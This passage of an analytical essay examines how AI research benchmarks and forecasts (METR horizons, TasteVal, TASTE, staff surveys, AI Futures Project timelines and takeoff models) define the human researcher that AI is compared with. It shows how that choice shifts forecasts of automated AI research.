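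The standard probably also rises with the length of the task, because METR averages the times of successful attempts only. Nearly every contractor finishes a ten-minute task. On a ten-hour task, weaker contractors are more likely to fail or give up, so the average is based on abler people. If those people are 1.5 times as fast as the typical contractor, a task METR rates at ten hours would take the typical contractor 15. Horizons measured against one fixed person would then have grown faster than METR reports.

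Even so, these longer tasks don't show how AI systems compare with a genius. A genius may be most valuable on problems that other people never solve, and METR can't average completion times for a problem that no contractor solves. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more for longer time horizons. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. The strongest models are therefore compared mostly with estimates of how long a person would take.

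Unlike most engineering work, the tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score the results. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when the work is judged as a whole rather than scored automatically. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of an engineer's ordinary work.

### Expenditure horizon

METR's newer measure, the *expenditure horizon*, uses money instead of working time. It is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. This crossover occurs because AI agents have tended to make cheap gains early and then stop finding improvements, like the robots in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

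In July 2026, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. To estimate the cost of human progress, it interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the contest's 82 records. Six of their improvements had taken 142 hours in all and cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI judge's estimates for all the recent records, corrected for its tendency to guess too low, came to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1%. If a(x) is the percentage gain an AI achieves by spending x dollars, its horizon is the x at which

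$$a(x) = \frac{x}{2{,}500}$$

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, most of which they spent on chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's.

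Newer models would probably do better. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 had 0.84 times the taste of the expert baseline, while Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times. A sufficiently good model would have no expenditure horizon, because it would achieve more than the human at every budget. METR says that if this were true throughout frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

For its human baseline, this measure uses the hours of some of the contest's best contributors but the wage of a junior AI researcher, for whom METR considers $300,000 a year a reasonable starting salary. The hours are probably also too low. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas during the year he set 18 records. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that METR counted.

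METR's own check shows how much the assumed cost matters:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

On the expenditure horizon, comparing an AI with a more able human can make the AI look better if that human is also more expensive. Suppose a star researcher earns ten times the junior wage and finds improvements four times as fast. A 1% gain then costs $6,250 instead of $2,500, and the AI's horizon rises. On the time horizon, the same star would make the AI look worse because the star works faster. The expenditure horizon helps a company decide whom to pay for the next improvement, but an AI could beat a genius on it simply because geniuses are expensive.

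### The experts in TasteVal

*TasteVal* has the strongest human baseline of these tests, because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people with research experience directly related to their problems and kept only the best attempt on each. They paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The experts then had up to 120 hours and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

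The experts earned $119 an hour, and an attempt cost $9,123 on average. Nearly all of that was pay, which implies about 75 hours of work. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The experts' rate comes to $238,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which is below even METR's junior salary and about a quarter of what most researchers at leading companies earn. Their pay doesn't show how good they were, though someone earning ten million dollars a year is unlikely to accept this kind of work. Their former employers don't show it either, since a person who recently left OpenAI may have been its best researcher or an average one.

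Everyone also had a clear score to aim for, which researchers at the frontier often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, and its taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had seen the rule, so the test didn't measure how much worse people would have done without it.

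### Agreeing with experts

*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of what to study, which is harder to score because a project's value may take years to become clear. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoids the wait by testing whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as people do.

*TASTE* recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and paid them at professional rates. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

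Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. Scores from other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first one, matched it 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and all the others were close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results.

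The 77% is often described as expert accuracy, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. It measures agreement. If each researcher is right with probability q and they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.87$$

A perfect judge would then score 87%. But researchers who have read the same papers probably share some of their mistakes. They could agree 77% of the time but be right only 60%. A perfect judge would then score 60%, the same as Fable 5. The 2025 test with known outcomes gives some reason to worry about this, because its researchers' majority vote did no better than guessing.

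Agreement is an especially poor test for genius, because a researcher who saw promise in an idea that everyone else dismissed would lose marks for it. The scale also ended at 5, for a proposal comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher, so it had no separate mark for a brilliant proposal.

Still, disagreeing with experts is usually not a sign of brilliance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI models' choices of problems and methods with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, and cautions that a close match doesn't imply better research. When experts judged the ideas that didn't match, without being told which came from AI, they considered the AI's unusual ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than the humans' unusual papers. Another test, *TastyBench*, measures taste by how quickly a paper gathers citations, though its creators suspect this measure is flawed.

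In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports a test comparing its models with its own researchers. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a model sees the record of a research session up to the point where the human took a detour, and proposes the next step. A second model that can see how the session turned out then judges whether the human's step or the AI's was better. Claude Mythos Preview's step was judged better about 60% of the time.

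Anthropic's researchers are the right population for a forecast about AI companies, but the test compares Mythos Preview with them only at points where they took a detour. If a detour means a step that turned out to waste time, even an ordinary alternative would often be better. Similarly, a chess player who replaced only a grandmaster's blunders would usually choose a better move. To measure whether Mythos Preview had better taste than the researchers, the test would also have to include moments when they chose well.

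### Asking the staff

Models became too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". After Anthropic contacted those five, one still hadn't answered directly, and the other 15 employees all put the chance below 50%.

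METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with this survey. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought replacement impossible and one who gave it a 49% chance would have chosen the same answer. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model, which could have lowered the result. The survey also asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, but mainly because of other evidence.

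Anthropic surveyed its staff again about the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. According to METR, 4 of 18 (22%) thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the surrounding software. For the weaker Opus 4.6, 31% had at first declined to call this unlikely. The surveys included too few people to rank even these two models correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers", but didn't specify whether this meant the best of them or the newest.

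Other surveys ask employees how much more they get done with AI, so each respondent's human baseline is an imagined version of themselves working without it. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median estimates were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for the value of the work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model were reporting that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

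Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort in informal polls and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's progress had only about doubled. If research labour had risen 12-fold, λ would have to be about 0.28 for the simple formula to produce that doubling. It's at least as likely that employees overestimated how much the AI helped them.

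### What a top-researcher baseline would take

None of these tests uses a known top researcher as its baseline. *TasteVal* comes closest in its design, and Anthropic's next-step test in the people it compares AI with. The NanoGPT trial uses some of the best people in its field, but that field is a contest with 38 contributors. METR also asked them how long their work had taken instead of giving them the same task as the AI.

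Anyone building such a test would have to choose the top researchers in advance, perhaps by asking their colleagues. Choosing whoever scored highest would reward luck, as in the 2025 prediction test. Median researchers from the same company would have to attempt the same problems with the same chips. Without their results, the test could show that an AI had beaten a top researcher, but not how much better that researcher was than a median one.

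Cost is a serious obstacle to testing very highly paid researchers. A researcher paid $10 million a year earns about $5,000 an hour, so 75 hours on one *TasteVal* problem would cost $375,000. One attempt at all eight would cost $3 million and take the researcher away from their job for nearly four months.

Even that would give only a rough answer. Opus 5.5 attempted each of seven problems six times, and the estimate of its taste is still very uncertain. A person making the same 42 attempts, at 75 hours each, would need more than a year and a half of full-time work, and would remember the solution after the first attempt at each problem. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between problems, so setting many different problems would be better than repeating a few.

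An AI company could avoid some of this by using research its staff are already doing. It could pick moments at random from its best researchers' projects, ask an AI for the next step, and run the human's experiment and the AI's with equal computing power. It could do the same for median researchers. If the company waited long enough for the results, this would test choices of direction as well as individual experiments. But it would use chips that the company wants for its own research, and outsiders might not see the results. When METR reported publicly on Anthropic's progress, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

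## How much does the choice of definition change a forecast?

No test compares AI with known top researchers, so forecasters have to estimate when AI will match them. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, moving from one milestone to the next has changed the date by about a year, while rebuilt forecasting models and new evidence have changed it by three to five years. The human comparison matters more for takeoff than for these dates, because the assumed gap between top and median researchers helps determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

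### Two milestones, one forecaster

The effect of a milestone is easiest to see when one person dates two of them at the same time. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project gave these dates for the Automated Coder (AC) in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
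| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's forecast that month also gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Changing the standard from the company's coding staff to its best researchers therefore moved his median by about 13 months. In a post that Zvi quotes, Lifland gave a median of about 2030 for SAR, so his two dates were also close together.

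The forecasters differed more from each other. Lifland expected AC 26 months later than Kokotajlo did, although both used the same definition. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for AC are 43 years apart.

All these dates are conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project settled on this condition only in August 2026. Before then, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some of the forecasters were assuming no such slowdown. Two people who agree on what a SAR is can still give different dates if one of them expects a treaty to slow AI development.

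By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must match top experts in nearly every field, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Extending the standard from AI research to almost all cognitive work made them less confident, but didn't add decades to their forecast.

The dates are close together because these forecasters expect progress to be very fast by then. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that human researchers would need 19 years to get from a SAR to a Superintelligent AI Researcher. That work would take nine months if research went 25 times as fast, as AI 2027 assumed it would with a SAR, but nine and a half years if it went only twice as fast. The choice of milestone therefore matters much more to someone who expects a slow takeoff.

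### Moving the threshold

The August update also contains a model simple enough to check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives programmers no help, so uplift minus 1 measures how much it helps. The model assumes that this quantity doubles every d months until it reaches the level required for AC:

$$\text{months until AC} = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

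Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The first row of the table uses these estimates, and each other row changes one of them.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required for AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | May 2029 |
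| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

In the project's full model, the required uplift is 32, which delays AC by less than four months. Even a threshold of 100 delays it by only a year, because a fivefold increase takes about that long at one doubling every five months.

Disagreement about how much AI already helps has a larger effect. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. The dates implied by 4 and 1.2 are about 20 months apart. Kokotajlo's actual forecast of November 2027 is earlier than the May 2028 date in the first row, presumably because in his full model the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more of the work.

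The AI Futures Project originally forecast when AC would arrive using time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI completes 80% of the time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for AC from 3 years to 1 year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of AC stayed the same, but he had changed his mind about which test result would show that an AI met it.

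Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about 18 months. He and his colleagues list several causes without saying how much each contributed, but a rough calculation suggests that the lower threshold could explain a third to a half of the shift. Going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time of 4 months and nearly nine at his old one of 5.5. The true share is probably smaller, because the project expects doublings to get faster at longer horizons. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no lower threshold for him, though both men had shortened their doubling times.

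A larger change in the threshold would change the forecast more. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had wondered whether AC would require a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is nearly three and a half years if each doubling takes 4 months.

The required horizon also depends on the kind of task. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the real research tasks AI can do, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, an AI could reach a one-year horizon on a benchmark long before it could do a year of an engineer's work, and a forecaster who used the benchmark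 would date AC too early. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures.

The project now also uses an AI company's revenue to estimate when AC will arrive. Kokotajlo guessed the settings for the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods separately, and all three gave nearly the same date, which he takes as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that fit their existing views, so the three methods may not be very independent.

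### How much of the work is "all" of it?

Thresholds expressed as a share of research can be much more sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that the share f of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\text{half}}}\right)^{v}$$

E is effective compute, E_half is the amount at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises. The left side of the equation is 9 at 90% automation and 99 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 11 to the power 1/v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which makes the factor between about 36 and 24,000.

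In early 2026, by his estimates, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from more computing power and 5-fold from better software. At that rate, the last step from 90% to 99% would take 1.4 to 3.9 years. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take almost as long.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is late 2032. He deliberately assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of the work, so under a definition that required 100%, the forecast from his model would be "never". A SAR has to do without human researchers entirely. A company could perhaps manage with 99.9% of the tasks automated, but somebody has to decide whether the remaining 0.1% is essential.

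### One milestone, two models

The AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman coder moved by almost five years between two versions of its model, even though the milestone stayed the same. With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 model predicted January 2027 and the December 2025 model predicted December 2031.

The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of this nearly five-year delay to a smaller effect of AI on research before it fully automates coding. The old model wrongly left out the increasing difficulty of improving software, and a bug overstated how much early AI systems help. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and counting the compute that experiments need adds about another. Revised settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons, account for the last year.

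One setting in the December model can change a forecast more than the choice between AC and SAR. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049, a difference of 21 years, while Kokotajlo's dates for AC and SAR are 13 months apart. Kwa doubts that anyone can define time horizons precisely enough to settle the setting's value.

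### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, new evidence moved the dates in the opposite direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before.

METR based much of this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. An earlier estimate, in the safety report for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

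Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. Overall progress was 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.

Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up so soon. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

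The estimate implies an earlier date for SAR even if progress never speeds up again, because AI is now making the remaining progress faster. It also suggests that less progress remains than the forecasters had thought. To estimate the new date, they ran many simulations with different settings and kept those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those reached SAR by February 2027.

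Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each point on the index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

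These dates span well over a year, even though they all come from one group, in the same month, for the same milestone. The earliest date is also sensitive to added constraints, and it moved later when the forecasters additionally required the simulated speed-up to be 1.2 in May 2026, because the futures that fitted both figures had slower growth.

Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. A change of definition can't explain this, because the November wording of SAR is, if anything, harder to meet. In August he expected AC in January 2030, and three months later he expected the more demanding SAR at least two years before that date.

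METR's estimate may be too high for this purpose. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the estimate covers "well specified tasks", and METR acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the real improvement. A SAR also has to choose what to study as well as the best people do, and that task is neither well specified nor easy to check.

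The baseline is another weak point. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than this baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Anthropic's policy, as revised in July 2026, compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, which is harder to beat than an average. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed even this threshold.

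Zvi accepts the evidence but draws a weaker conclusion from it. He agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. He says he had already allowed for most of the acceleration because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months.

### What the expert surveys disagree about

The choice of definition seems to have a far larger effect in a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116, 69 years later, for machines being able to take over every human occupation.

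But an occupation consists of tasks. If unaided machines could beat people at every task, they could presumably do every job too, so the second date should be no later than the first. The respondents may have pictured a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and something more abstract when they read "task". Respondents also gave very different answers about the same milestone when asked for its probability by a given year instead of the year in which it would reach a given probability. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to reflect the wording of the question and how little thought people had given it, rather than a real difference between the two achievements.

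In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question closer to the one in this debate, which was whether AI progress would become three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, took part.

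| What the participants were told to assume | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI's abilities | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups answered the same questions, so the official definition can't explain the gap between 20% and 8%. Most of the gap disappeared once everyone assumed that AI could do month-long projects. That suggests the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would be able to do such projects, and had fewer doubts about what would follow.

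Forecasts also depended on the kind of evidence for parity. Assuming that AI had succeeded on a set of day-long research tasks hardly changed anyone's forecast, since many participants expected that by 2027 anyway. When the experts instead assumed that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. All these conditions describe an AI that matches human researchers, but the experts' probability of a threefold acceleration ranged from about a fifth to over a half, depending on the condition.

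Participants may also have understood the acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel again in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

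The panel's AI has to succeed in every such occupation, while a TED-AI may fail at 5% of remote jobs. However, the panel sets a lower standard on rank, because the 90th percentile is only 1.3 standard deviations (SDs) above the median, while the best of 2 million professionals is about 5 SDs above it. The two milestones could be 20 years apart only if the last few occupations were very hard for AI to master.

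Timing explains some of the difference, because the panel answered about six months before METR published its estimate. Lifland moved his date for SAR by three years when he saw that estimate, so some panellists might have moved theirs too. The groups also disagreed about how AI progress works. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research, while someone who expects steady progress could accept all of its definitions and still answer 2050.

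### Where the top researcher enters takeoff

Takeoff forecasts depend more directly on the human comparison. The AI Futures Project considers what would happen if, after AI had fully automated research, only its research taste kept improving, with no new chips or better coding. Each doubling of uplift would then take b times as long as the one before. Progress would accelerate if b were below 1 and gradually slow if it were above 1.

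Two opposing effects determine b. Better software gives AI better taste, which raises the pace of research, but it also leaves harder ideas to find. If S is the quality of the software, m the strength of the first effect and β the strength of the second, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

Uplift grows in proportion to taste, or S to the power m, so doubling it requires S to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/m. By the end of that doubling, the pace has changed by this factor raised to the power m − β. The next doubling needs the same proportional growth in S at the new pace, so it takes

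$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m\,-\,1}$$

times as long. The December 2025 median has the same form, with 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m:

$$b = 2^{\,0.315/0.248\,-\,1} \approx 1.2$$

In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone doesn't make progress accelerate. The result is very uncertain. In 38% of the project's simulations b was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7, roughly the value in the April 2025 model.

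The top researcher's assumed taste affects the forecast through m. Nobody had directly measured how much AI's taste improves with effective compute, so the project estimated how many SDs AI moves up the human scale and how much each SD raises taste. If the top researcher has R times the median researcher's taste and is 3.1 SD above the median, each SD multiplies taste by R to the power 1/3.1, so m is proportional to the logarithm of R. For b to fall to 1, m must rise by 27%, from 0.248 to 0.315, which requires raising R from 3.7 to about 5.3.

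The next table keeps everything else in the model fixed and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| R | Where the figure comes from | b | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 2025 survey, research taste only | 1.33 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 3.7 | December 2025 model | 1.21 | 3.8 years | 13 years |
| 4 | Lifland's August 2026 estimate | 1.15 | 3.4 years | 10 years |
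| 5.3 | Value at which b is 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 6.25 | 2025 survey, all research skills | 0.94 | 2.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 | Low estimate against the median researcher worldwide | 0.82 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

The figures of 3.25 and 6.25 come from the same survey, and a forecaster who mistook 6.25 for the figure for taste alone would cut the time for ten doublings from 25 years to under 4. In the last row, the forecaster makes a similar mistake by comparing the company's best researcher with the world's median researcher but still treating the distance as 3.1 SD.

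Real takeoffs wouldn't follow this table exactly. Companies keep buying chips and improving their coding agents, which makes takeoff faster than b alone implies. But ten doublings would raise uplift a thousandfold, and taste may well reach its limit before then, which would slow takeoff. Since August 2026, the project's model has also included the time and compute needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

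How fast AI climbs the human scale matters at least as much as R. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of this speed from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo used 3. Their values of R were much closer together. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 4, and Halstead used 4.35. If the rest of the December formula stayed the same, b would be about 1.07 for Lifland, 0.92 for Halstead and 0.89 for Kokotajlo. On Halstead's and Kokotajlo's figures, taste alone would make progress accelerate, mainly because they expect AI to climb faster.

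The choice of human doesn't change how quickly AI improves. A forecaster who compared AI with the worldwide median instead of the company's would get the same b after adjusting R, the number of SDs and the climbing speed to match. The formula includes the human ratio only because forecasters have been using people to estimate m. If a laboratory measured how much more its AI learned from each experiment after every tenfold gain in effective compute, it could calculate m without knowing anything about its best researcher.
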